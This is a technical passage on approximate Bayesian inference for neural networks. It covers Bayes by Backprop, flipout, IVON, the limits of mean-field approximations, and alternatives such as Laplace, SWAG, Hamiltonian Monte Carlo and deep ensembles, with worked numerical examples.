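Graves's method used biased estimates of the gradient. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, removed the bias and extended the method to priors that are not Gaussian. Their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, stores two numbers for each weight, the mean $m$ and a parameter $\rho$ that determines the spread through $s = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$. This formula gives a positive $s$ for any value of $\rho$. One training update has six steps:

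1. Draw a number $\varepsilon$ from a standard Gaussian for each weight.
2. Form the weight $w = m + s\varepsilon$.
3. Run a minibatch, a small random part of the training set, through the network with these weights and compute the negative log-likelihood.
4. Add the minibatch's share of the KL term.
5. Backpropagate to get the gradients with respect to $m$ and $\rho$.
6. Move both a small step against their gradients.

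A prediction averages the network's outputs over several draws made in the same way.

Step 2 is the reparameterisation trick. The ELBO is an average over a distribution whose parameters, the mean $m$ and spread $s$, are being adjusted, and a weight $w$ drawn directly from that distribution cannot be differentiated with respect to them. Writing $w = m + s\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise, makes $w$ differentiable in both. The derivative of $w$ is 1 with respect to $m$ and $\varepsilon$ with respect to $s$. Backpropagation computes $g$, the gradient of the loss at the sampled weight, so the data contribute $g$ to the gradient for $m$ and $g\varepsilon$ to the gradient for $s$.

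In the one-weight model, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood at $w$ is $5w - 5$. When averaged over the noise, this term contributes $5m - 5$ to the gradient for $m$ and $5s$ to the gradient for $s$. The KL term contributes $m$ and $s - 1/s$. Setting the totals to zero gives $m = 5/6$ and $s^2 = 1/6$, the mean and variance of the exact posterior.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. If an epoch, one pass through the data, consists of $M$ minibatches, the loss for each should include $1/M$ of the KL term, so that the epoch counts the term once. With 200 examples in ten minibatches of 20, a tenth of the KL term is added to the *summed* loss of the 20 examples in each minibatch. Most software *averages* the loss over the minibatch instead, so the correct factor is 1/200. Adding the whole KL term to an averaged loss would give it 200 times too much weight.

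Blundell and colleagues also tried splitting the KL term unevenly across minibatches. The first minibatch of each epoch gets about half of the term, and each later minibatch gets half as much as the one before. This worked well in their experiments, and they suggest that it helps early in training, when the data have hardly changed the weights.

Their implementation estimates the KL term from the sampled weights, using $\log q(w) - \log p(w)$, whereas earlier work used an exact formula. Sampling gave neither better nor worse results when an exact formula existed, but it also allowed priors without one. Their best-performing prior was a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian. In Valdenegro-Toro's description of the method, the default standard deviations of the two components are 1.5 and 0.1.

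### Reducing the noise in the gradients

Each update uses a random draw of the weights, so its gradient is noisy. A larger minibatch should reduce the noise by averaging, but all the examples in a minibatch normally share one draw. Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, show that this limits the benefit. If $N$ is the number of examples in the minibatch, the variance of the gradient is

$$\frac{\alpha}{N} + \frac{N-1}{N}(\beta + \gamma),$$

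where $\alpha$ is the variance for a single example and $\beta + \gamma$ is the covariance that the shared draw creates between examples. Only the first term shrinks as $N$ grows.

A separate draw of the weights for every example would remove the covariance, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so a minibatch of 100 would need 100 million random numbers. Local reparameterisation, which Kingma and colleagues introduced in 2015, samples the layer's outputs instead and needs only 1,000 random numbers per example. It relies on the fact that a weighted sum of independent Gaussian weights is itself Gaussian. For inputs $x_i$ and weights with means $m_i$ and standard deviations $s_i$, the output has mean $\sum_i x_i m_i$ and variance $\sum_i x_i^2 s_i^2$. For example, inputs of 1 and 2 and weights with means 0.5 and 0.3 and standard deviations of 0.1 give an output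 with mean 1.1 and variance 0.05. The exact version applies only to fully connected layers that use each weight once, which excludes convolutional networks.

Flipout covers those as well. It draws one set of weight noise for the minibatch and flips the signs of the noise in a different random pattern for each example. The sign applied to each weight's noise is the product of a random sign for the weight's input and another for its output. Because Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, flipping signs does not change its distribution, so the gradient remains unbiased. Flipout eliminates $\beta$ and leaves $\gamma$, which was much smaller than $\beta$ in every network that Wen and colleagues examined. It requires a second matrix multiplication per layer, which roughly doubles the time per update if the two run in sequence.

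Flipout helps more with larger minibatches. For example, if $\alpha = 100$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, it reduces the variance from 1.11 to 0.11 with a minibatch of 1,000 examples, but only from 10.9 to 10.0 with a minibatch of ten. A training set of forty examples is too small for large minibatches, so flipout helps much less there.

### Why the KL term can swamp a small dataset

For a standard Gaussian prior, the KL term of a single weight is

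$$\text{KL}\left(\mathcal{N}(m, s^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(s^2 + m^2 - 1 - \log s^2\right).$$

A weight with mean $m = 0.5$ and standard deviation $s = 0.1$ adds $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.01 + 0.25 - 1 + 4.61) = 1.93$ nats (units of the natural logarithm) to the KL divergence from a standard normal prior. Nearly all of this comes from the small standard deviation, since a weight with the same $s$ and a mean of zero adds 1.81 nats.

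A network with a million such weights has a KL term of 1.93 million nats. A classifier that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a log loss of 2.30 nats per example, so even perfect predictions on 200 examples would improve the log-likelihood by only 461 nats, enough to offset the KL term of about 240 weights. Perfect predictions on the 60,000 training images of MNIST would gain 138,000 nats, and offsetting the whole KL term would take about 840,000 examples. In regression, the possible gain depends on the assumed noise variance and can be much larger if that variance is small.

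A weight whose approximate posterior equals its prior adds nothing to the KL penalty in the ELBO. When data are few and weights are many, the ELBO may therefore be highest when almost all the weights stay at the prior and the network learns very little. Exact Bayesian inference may still learn more, because the exact posterior can include dependencies between weights, which a distribution with independent weights cannot represent. These dependencies can determine the function even while each weight on its own remains uncertain.

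Practitioners often respond by multiplying the KL term by a factor below one. A factor of 0.1 has the same optimum as multiplying the log-likelihood by ten, so the 200 days of river data would count as 2,000. In the one-weight model, this factor moves the posterior mean from 0.83 to 0.98 and cuts the standard deviation from 0.41 to 0.14. This sharpened posterior is narrower than the stated prior and noise model justify. A network trained this way may predict better, but that improvement is not evidence for the posterior that training was supposed to approximate.

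### Fragile training, and a version without sampling

Bayes by Backprop is sensitive to the initial standard deviations of the weights. If a unit adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1 and every weight has a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 3.2, which can hide a useful signal. Starting at 0.01 reduces the noise to 0.32, but each weight then initially adds at least 4.1 nats to the KL term.

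The prior variance matters as well. With a prior standard deviation of $\tau$, the KL term becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s^2 + m^2}{\tau^2} - 1 - \log\frac{s^2}{\tau^2}\right).$$

The weight with $m = 0.5$ and $s = 0.1$ adds 12.5 nats to the KL term under a prior with $\tau = 0.1$, 1.93 nats with $\tau = 1$ and 4.1 nats with $\tau = 10$. Summed over a whole network, these differences mean that the choice of $\tau$ can determine how much the network learns, even though nobody has a strong opinion about which value to use.

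Wu, Nowozin and colleagues (2018), in *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that this fragility explains why few practitioners used variational Bayesian networks. They say a successful implementation has to get the initialisation, the prior variances and the gradient noise right. Their method trains without sampling and chooses the prior variances automatically.

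To avoid sampling, the method calculates the distribution of each layer's outputs from the distribution of its inputs. Each output is a sum of many terms, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian, and a mean and a covariance matrix describe it. For ReLU units, the mean after the nonlinearity has an exact formula and the covariance has a close approximation. Repeating this layer by layer gives an approximate mean $\bar{f}$ and variance $v$ for the network's output. If the noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected log-likelihood of a target $y$ is then

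$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(y - \bar{f})^2 + v}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The variance $v$ penalizes disagreement between networks at the training inputs. This expression is deterministic, so the gradients contain no sampling noise. Wu and colleagues checked the output distributions of a network with two hidden layers of 128 units against 20,000 sampled networks and found a close match before and after training.

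For layers of practical size, tracking the full covariance took about as long as drawing 300 samples. Tracking only the variances took about as long as drawing one sample and kept most of the accuracy. On standard regression datasets, the deterministic method reached better predictive log-likelihoods than sampling did. The models were identical, so the difference comes from the fitting.

Choosing the prior variances automatically is an example of empirical Bayes, which estimates the prior from the data. For the single weight above, the KL term is smallest at $\tau^2 = m^2 + s^2$, or $\tau = 0.51$. Wu and colleagues place a prior on the variances and derive a formula for their best values. They report test performance at least as good as with manual tuning.

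Blundell and colleagues had found the opposite when they adjusted the prior by gradient descent. The prior has few parameters and adapts quickly, so it fitted the poor early weights and then held the network near them. The two results do not contradict each other, since they concern different procedures, but they suggest that learning a prior is safe only if there is some limit on how it adapts.

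### IVON

Most large networks are trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales its steps using running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) maximises the ELBO with an algorithm of nearly the same form. *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (Shen, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) developed IVON from earlier work on natural gradients.

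Ordinary gradient descent treats a shift of 0.1 in a weight's mean as the same step whatever the weight's standard deviation $s$. If $s = 1$, the shift barely changes the distribution, and the KL divergence between old and new is 0.005. If $s = 0.01$, the same shift is ten standard deviations, and the divergence is 50. Mohan and Scaife (2025), in *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*, explain that natural-gradient methods measure a step by how much it changes the distribution. For a Gaussian, this leads to larger steps for uncertain weights and smaller ones for weights that the data determine closely.

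To do this, IVON needs the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the gradient changes as a weight moves. One update works as follows, where $\delta$ is the strength of the L2 penalty that represents the prior and $\lambda$ is normally the number of training examples:

1. Draw weights $w = m + s\varepsilon$, as in Bayes by Backprop.
2. Compute the gradient $\hat{g}$ of the average loss on a minibatch.
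3. Estimate the curvature as $\hat{h} = \hat{g}\,(w - m)/s^2$.
4. Update a running average $g$ of the gradients and a much slower running average $h$ of the curvatures.
5. Move the mean: $m \leftarrow m - a\,(g + \delta m)/(h + \delta)$, where $a$ is the learning rate.
6. Set the spread: $s = 1/\sqrt{\lambda(h + \delta)}$.

Step 3 works because raising a weight raises its gradient where the loss curves steeply upwards. Multiplying the gradient by the noise and averaging measures this relationship. In the one-weight model, the gradient of the average loss is $2.5(w - 1)$, so the true curvature is 2.5. Suppose $m = 1.2$ and $s = 0.1$. A draw of $\varepsilon = 1$ gives $w = 1.3$, a gradient of 0.75 and a curvature estimate of 7.5. A draw of $\varepsilon = -1$ gives $w = 1.1$, a gradient of 0.25 and an estimate of −2.5. Both estimates are far from the true curvature, but their average equals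 it.

The example also shows that individual estimates vary widely and can be negative, so the average in step 4 must change slowly. A negative $h$ could make the spread meaningless, so IVON adds a small correction to the running average that guarantees it stays positive.

Step 6 computes the weight's variance from the curvature of the loss. The variance is small where the loss curves steeply, because small changes in the weight make the fit much worse, and it stays close to the prior's where the loss is flat, because the data barely constrain the weight. With $\lambda = 2$ examples, a curvature of 2.5 and $\delta = 0.5$, the variance is $1/(2 \times 3) = 1/6$, which again matches the exact posterior.

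The curvature estimate adds almost no computation because it reuses the minibatch gradient. An earlier natural-gradient method, VOGN, squares each example's gradient separately and took 0.68 hours to train ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, while IVON and AdamW, a common variant of Adam, each took 0.38 hours. IVON also stores no more numbers than Adam. It keeps $m$, $g$ and $h$ for each weight and calculates $s$ from $h$, while Adam keeps the weight and its two running averages.

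Shen and colleagues used IVON to train GPT-2 language models with up to 773 million weights. IVON has since been used to fine-tune language models too. Their smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 reveals more about the source of the gains, because it evaluates the means alone as well as an average over 64 draws. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard point-estimate method for such networks.

| Training and prediction | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
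|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, point estimate | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| IVON, means only | 92.5% | 0.256 | 0.034 |
| IVON, average of 64 draws | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |

Most of the gain in accuracy over SGD appears with the posterior means alone, so it comes from training with noisy weights rather than from averaging predictions. Averaging accounts for most of the gain in calibration. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the means of an 11-million-weight network were worse calibrated than SGD, with an ECE of 0.152 against 0.113, and averaging reduced the ECE to 0.021. Both variational methods use the same Gaussian family, but Bayes by Backprop did slightly worse than SGD on every measure, so the choice of optimiser mattered a great deal. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so these results don't show how IVON behaves when data are few.

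### What later work found about tuning

IVON starts from an assumed curvature $h_0$, which determines the initial spread of the weights. Shen and colleagues varied it for ResNet-20 and found that a poor choice can ruin training. With $h_0 = 0.5$, the initial standard deviation is about 0.006 and the network reached 92.7% accuracy. With $h_0 = 0.01$, accuracy was 86.7%. With $h_0 = 0.001$, the initial standard deviation is about 0.14 and the network learned nothing, ending at 9.9% accuracy, which is chance level for ten classes. Its ECE of 0.003 was still the lowest in the experiment, because its constant confidence of 10% matched its accuracy. Setting $h_0$ too high reduced accuracy less than setting it too low, with an accuracy of 92.3% and an ECE of 0.033 at $h_0 = 5$.

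Their tuning guide also recommends keeping about 0.99999 of the old value in the running average of the curvature at each step, and warns that 0.9999 or less can make training unstable. For most experiments they set $\lambda$ to the number of examples, but found that larger values could help when fine-tuning on very small datasets. A larger $\lambda$ has the same effect as a smaller KL term.

Mohan and Scaife reached similar conclusions when they trained IVON to classify radio galaxies. IVON was sensitive to $h_0$, and 0.5 worked best of the five values they tried. The best $\lambda$ was ten times the number of examples, which gave the KL term a tenth of its proper weight. With these settings, IVON had a test error of 3.1%, compared with 3.9% for Bayes by Backprop, and a lower calibration error, although the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Training took 25 minutes,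 compared with 40 for Bayes by Backprop and seven days for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a much more exact method that draws samples from the posterior itself. But IVON was worse than Bayes by Backprop at recognising that galaxy images from another telescope were unfamiliar.

Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained small transformers on modular arithmetic and compared IVON with a last-layer Laplace approximation, which trains a network conventionally and then fits a Gaussian to the weights of its final layer. On the hardest test, with new tasks and new inputs, the conventionally trained networks were accurate in more settings than those trained with IVON. IVON was competitive only when given the largest shares of the training data.

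The worst results come from the smallest network. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (Herbrich, Schlosser and colleagues, 2026) fitted a network of 83 weights to 200 simulated observations of a curve. The paper's own method, DMA, passes means and variances forward through the network for each example, then passes Gaussian summaries of what the target implies back to each weight and combines them with that weight's prior. It does not follow the gradient of an ELBO and has no learning rate to tune.

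Of 160 combinations of three IVON settings, only 26 reached a training log loss below 1 in 500 epochs. With the best combination, training diverged on 14 of 20 new datasets. On the other six, the median log loss outside the range of the training inputs was 2.11, compared with 0.79 for DMA over all 20.

This is evidence that IVON can fail badly on small problems, but it was tested under unfavourable settings. The slowest curvature average in the search was 0.9999, which Shen and colleagues specifically warn about, and the search did not include $h_0$. On one dataset where IVON did converge, after 2,000 epochs, it scored −0.40 outside the training range, compared with 0.54 for DMA (lower is better). A diagonal Laplace approximation, which fits an independent Gaussian to each weight after conventional training, did about as well as DMA across the 20 datasets. So the failures point to an unstable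 optimiser and do not show that a Gaussian with independent weights was inadequate for this problem.

### Prediction without sampling

A variational network has to average its predictions over many draws of its weights. Shen and colleagues used 64 draws for their image classifiers, and Mohan and Scaife used 200. Using only the mean weights takes one pass but discards the uncertainty. Averaging very few draws can be less accurate than using the means. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, an IVON network was 77.2% accurate with its mean weights and 76.4% accurate with an average of two draws.

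These ImageNet figures come from *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a way to approximate the average in a single pass. Like deterministic variational inference, the method carries means and variances through the network, but only at prediction time, after IVON has trained the weights. For a layer that multiplies an input with mean $\mu_x$ and variance $v_x$ by a weight with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the output has mean $m\mu_x$ and variance $(s^2 + m^2)v_x + s^2\mu_x^2$. The method sums these means and variances over the inputs and ignores correlations between units.

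The nonlinear parts are the difficult ones. A 2025 method called Streamlining approximates each of them with a straight line through the mean, so it computes the means as if there were no uncertainty. For a ReLU whose input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this gives an output mean of 0, when the true value is 0.40. Wieczorek and colleagues use exact formulas for ReLUs and a new approximation for normalisation layers, which rescale a layer's values by their spread. Errors still accumulate with depth, so the team also uses held-out data to fit a few factors that rescale the variances.

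Computing the result takes two to three times as long as one ordinary pass. On NLVR2, a test of reasoning about pairs of photographs, the model could answer 23.5% of the questions with 1% of those answers wrong, compared with 17.1% using the means alone and 21.8% averaging four draws. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's outputs by one constant before they are converted to probabilities, reduced the calibration error of the means just as well without the extra computing time. But the share of questions the means could answer at that error rate stayed at 17.1%, because temperature scaling cannot change which answers are the most confident when each question has only two options.

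The main comparisons use at most four draws, so they do not show how closely the method approximates a full average. The method also needs held-out examples for the rescaling factors, and a project with only forty examples can set few aside.

### Costs compared with point-estimate training

The table compares the methods with a point estimate that takes one pass per prediction.

| Method | Numbers per weight in the fitted model | Cost of training | Cost of a prediction |
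|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 1 | One forward and backward pass per update | One pass |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2 | About the same per update, or double with flipout | One pass per draw |
| Deterministic variational inference | 2 | Similar to one draw with variances only, or about 300 with full covariances | One pass with means and variances |
| IVON | 2 | Equal to AdamW for ResNet-20, about 20% more for GPT-2 | One pass per draw, or two to three passes' time without sampling |

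IVON used the same amount of memory as AdamW for ResNet-20 and 17% more for a GPT-2 model with 355 million weights. Prediction without sampling roughly doubles the memory of a forward pass, because it stores a variance as well as a mean for every value in the network.

For large models in heavy use, the main obstacle is the amount of computation needed for prediction. A network for the river forecast is so small that even 200 passes take negligible time. Tuning it takes more effort, because the prior variance, the initial spread and the weight of the KL term all affect the result, and someone with 200 days of data has to choose them using whatever days can be held back from training.

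## How far the approximations differ from the exact posterior

An approximate posterior gives useful uncertainty estimates only if it preserves how much the predictions of plausible networks differ. The mean-field Gaussian treats the weights as independent, and an example with two weights shows how this affects predictions.

### Two correlated weights

Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and the exact posterior is Gaussian, with a variance of 1 for each weight and a correlation of 0.9. Such a posterior arises when one input rises whenever the other falls in the training data. Those data determine the difference between the weights fairly well but leave their sum uncertain.

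Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, give the best mean-field approximation to a Gaussian. It has the correct means, and the variance of weight $i$ is $1/(\Sigma^{-1})_{ii}$, where $\Sigma$ is the exact covariance matrix. Here

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

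so each weight gets a variance of 0.19. This is the variance that one weight would have if we knew the other. The exact posterior is a long, narrow ridge, and the KL divergence heavily penalises an approximation that puts probability outside it. An approximation without correlations cannot tilt to follow the ridge, so it shrinks until it fits inside.

| Inputs | Prediction | Exact variance | Mean-field variance |
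|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | $w_1$ | 1 | 0.19 |
| (1, 1) | $w_1 + w_2$ | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| (1, −1) | $w_1 - w_2$ | 0.2 | 0.38 |

The variance of the sum is ten times too small, while the variance of the difference is almost twice too large. The error depends on which combination of weights a prediction uses, so the same model can be overconfident for some inputs and underconfident for others. In this example, the model is overconfident where that does the most harm, on the unfamiliar input (1, 1), because the training inputs resembled (1, −1).

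The problem can get worse with more weights. If 100 weights each have variance 1 and all pairwise correlations are 0.9, the mean-field variance of each weight is 0.10, and the variance of their sum falls from 9,010 to about 10. Margossian and Saul prove that for a Gaussian posterior the mean-field variances are never too large, and that at least one is too small whenever the weights are correlated. In their experiments with other posteriors, individual variances were sometimes too large but were too small on average.

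Replacing the KL divergence with another measure of closeness would not remove the problem. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that an approximation with independent components cannot match both the variances and the precisions of a correlated distribution. In the example, restoring each weight's variance to 1 would give the sum and the difference a variance of 2 each, which is still too small for the sum and ten times too large for the difference.

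### Uncertainty between groups of data

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the mean-field assumption also distorts the predictions of ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

Any mean-field Gaussian limits the variance of the network's output between two inputs on opposite sides of the origin. At a point on the line between them that is closer to the origin than either, the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. Suppose the river record contains dry days and storms but no days of moderate rain, and rescaling puts the dry days at −1 and the storms at 1. If the output variance is 0.01 at both, it cannot exceed 0.02 at 0, where there are no data. Monte Carlo dropout has an even tighter limit in these networks if it does not drop the inputs, since the variance in the gap cannot exceed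 the larger of the variances at the two ends.

Much of the proof rests on one formula. If we fix the first layer's weights, the variance of the output is

$$\text{Var}(f(x)) = \sum_i \text{Var}(v_i)\,\text{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2 + \text{Var}(b),$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $i$, $v_i$ is its outgoing weight and $b$ is the output bias. Each squared ReLU is a convex function of $x$, so their weighted sum is convex too and cannot bulge upwards between two points. Correlations between the outgoing weights would add terms that can be negative, which would allow a bulge. Since the result follows from the form of the approximation, a better optimiser or a different prior cannot change it.

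Foong and colleagues then checked whether exact inference has the same limitation. They trained a network with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points, using the mean-field approximation and Monte Carlo dropout, and compared the predictions with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and from the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Gaussian process agreed closely, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. The mean-field network and Monte Carlo dropout were as confident between the clusters as at them.

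These differences had severe consequences when the methods used their uncertainty estimates to decide which examples to label. Each method started with five random examples of ship-engine data and chose 50 more, always taking the example with the highest predictive variance. The table shows the resulting test error, on a scale where predicting the average for every example scores about 1.

| Method | One hidden layer: chosen | One hidden layer: random | Four hidden layers: chosen | Four hidden layers: random |
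|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, the mean-field network chose far worse examples than random selection did. It never sampled the clusters nearest the centre of the data, where the theorem predicts that its uncertainty will be too low. The Gaussian process, which corresponds to the same kind of model with exact inference, benefited greatly from choosing its own examples.

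### Whether depth solves the problem

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that the mean-field assumption matters much less in deeper networks, because multiplying layers creates correlations. For example, suppose a small linear network has output $v(u_1x_1 + u_2x_2)$, where all three weights are independent. The effective weights on the inputs, $vu_1$ and $vu_2$, are correlated because they share $v$. If $v$ has mean 0 and variance 1, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ each have mean 1 and variance 0.11, the correlation is about 0.9.

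Foong and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide mean-field network with two hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions, and Farquhar and colleagues extend the result to the full predictive distribution. Neither proof shows that maximising the ELBO will find the right distribution, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution they construct may have a very low ELBO.

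Their main empirical evidence comes from networks of about 1,000 weights. They sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, kept the samples around one peak, and fitted two Gaussians to them, one with correlations between weights and one without. Leaving out the correlations lost a lot of information in shallow networks and very little in deep ones.

Foong and colleagues compared predictions instead of weights and found little benefit from depth. Between the two clusters, the mean-field standard deviation was often about ten times too small. When they started training from a solution with the correct uncertainty in the gap, maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty. This suggests that the objective contributes to the error, as well as the family of distributions.

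*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) later reported a more favourable result. A mean-field network with three layers of 100 units was clearly less certain between groups of data, although still more certain than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This result came from searching over how strongly to weight the prior against the data, so it shows that the behaviour is achievable, but the standard ELBO may not produce it. For small regression problems with gaps in the inputs, the evidence favours Foong and colleagues.

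### Units that stay at the prior

Weights left at the prior add nothing to the KL term, so maximising the ELBO can switch off whole hidden units. In *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, Trippe and Turner (2018) trained a mean-field network with 50 hidden units on 506 house-price records. In 39 of the units, the outgoing weight was almost certainly near zero and all the incoming weights were at the prior.

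The house-price data have 13 inputs, so a unit has 13 incoming weights and one outgoing weight, ignoring its bias. If each has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, together they add 27 nats to the KL term of the ELBO under a standard Gaussian prior. If the outgoing weight instead has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, the incoming weights can return to the prior, where they add nothing, and the total falls to 4.1 nats. Switching the unit off in this way raises the ELBO unless the unit improves the expected log-likelihood by about 23 nats.

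With few examples, the posterior should be uncertain about most outgoing weights, but the approximation is confident that they are zero. Trippe and Turner also simulated data from networks with known weights and started training at those weights. Units still switched off, and more did so when there was less data. On the house-price data, the fit to the training set worsened late in training, which is a sign of underfitting.

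More flexible approximations did not necessarily predict better. Across six small datasets, the most consistent variational method used a fixed amount of noise on the weights throughout training, so it could not switch units off in this way. An approximation with full correlations within each layer was usually worse than mean-field, but it could not use local reparameterisation, so noisier gradients may partly explain its poor performance.

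In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) study networks with tanh and similar activations. They prove that, with Gaussian noise and a fixed dataset, the best mean-field predictive distribution approaches the prior's as the network gets wider, at any depth. The prior is itself one of the candidate approximations, so the best approximation's KL term cannot exceed its improvement in fit over the prior. That improvement has a bound that does not depend on width, and as the bounded KL term is spread over more weights, its effect on the output shrinks to zero. The exact posterior still depends on the data in this limit.

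The theorem does not extend to ReLU networks in general, and its bounds are too loose to be of much use for networks of ordinary width. But in an experiment with targets of −1 and 1, a tanh network with over 1,000 units predicted values within about 0.01 of the prior mean. Adding units to a mean-field network can therefore make it learn less from a small dataset.

### Other ways to approximate the posterior

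The Laplace approximation centers a Gaussian on a trained network's MAP estimate. Its covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior at that point. In the one-weight model the curvature is 6, so the variance is 1/6, and the approximation is exact because the posterior is Gaussian. For a network, it captures correlations between weights near one peak but misses any skew and all other peaks. The full curvature matrix of a network with 10,000 weights has 100 million entries, so practitioners often keep only its diagonal or apply the method only to the last layer. The last-layer version leaves out uncertainty in the earlier layers' weights.

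Monte Carlo dropout switches off a different random set of units in each pass, so it can represent disagreement between subnetworks of one trained network. The spread of its predictions depends on the dropout rate, which the user usually fixes. Foong and colleagues cite a result that duplicating the whole dataset leaves the method's predictive distribution unchanged, whereas an exact posterior would narrow.

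SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) continues training with a constant learning rate and records the weights after each epoch. It then fits a Gaussian to the recorded weights. The Gaussian's covariance combines the variance of each weight with correlations estimated from the most recent epochs. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method is justified by an analysis in which gradient descent with a constant learning rate behaves like sampling from an approximate posterior.

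SWAG can be run with or without correlations between weights, which makes it possible to test their effect in large networks. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two versions on ImageNet and concluded that they perform about equally well. The accuracy and log loss results support that, but including correlations lowered the ECE from 0.046 to 0.020 in one network and from 0.057 to 0.028 in another. Correlations therefore seem to have mattered for calibration even in networks this deep.

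Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling adds noise to gradient descent. If $U(w)$ is the negative log posterior, its simplest update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla U(w) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and a minibatch supplies an estimate of the gradient. The weights never settle, and after a while they visit each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. The method assumes no Gaussian shape and keeps correlations, but large steps distort the result. In the one-weight model with exact gradients, a step size of 0.01 gives a variance of 0.172, close to the true 0.167, while a step size of 0.1 gives 0.238. Minibatch noise adds a further error.

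Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the surface $U(w)$. Each iteration gives the particle a random push, simulates its path using gradients from the whole dataset, and accepts or rejects the end point to correct for simulation errors. Given enough time, the samples follow the exact posterior. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran the method on modern image and text networks using 512 specialised processors. One sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the data, so they present the method as a reference for judging others.

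A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starts and averages their predictions. It needs no new training algorithm, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of networks. Each network is a point estimate, so the ensemble captures differences between separately trained solutions but, as Jospin and colleagues note, does not estimate the uncertainty around each one.

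### One region of good weights or several

Mean-field Gaussians, Laplace approximations and SWAG all approximate the posterior around a single solution, and Monte Carlo dropout produces variations of a single trained network. Networks this similar probably make the same mistakes away from the training data, so their predictions may differ too little there.

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) compared networks by the functions they compute, so that reordered copies of one network would not count as different. Networks sampled along one training path made similar predictions, even when their weights were far apart. Networks from different random starts made distinctly different predictions. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), researchers commonly attribute the success of deep ensembles to this diversity.

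However, a single region can contain more diversity than a Gaussian around its centre captures. Izmailov and colleagues ran several independent chains of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and compared the variation within and between them. For about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, and 98% on a set of film reviews, one chain captured nearly as much variation as several. A sampler that travels far enough may therefore not need many starting points, at least for predictions, although some individual weights differed greatly between chains. Deep ensembles also gave predictions closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than standard variational inference did.

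The approaches can be combined by fitting a local distribution around every member of an ensemble. Jordahn and colleagues tested this on two image datasets, one text dataset and one of molecules, training each network 30 times and forming ensembles of up to 20. They ranked five methods by log predictive density, with 1 as the best rank. For single networks, SWAG had an average rank of 1.4 and the point estimate 4.6. For ensembles of 20, SWAG had an average rank of 3.1 and the plain ensemble 2.2. Adding local distributions helped single networks but usually hurt large ensembles, at least on test data similar to the training data.

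### VIKING

*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) fits a variational distribution in which all the weights can be correlated. A large network's weights can change in many directions without changing the loss on any training example. VIKING gives these directions one variance and all the remaining directions another. In the two-weight example, the training data constrain the difference between the weights but not their sum. A variance of 1.9 along the direction that changes the sum and 0.1 along the direction that changes the difference reproduces the exact posterior, including the correlation.

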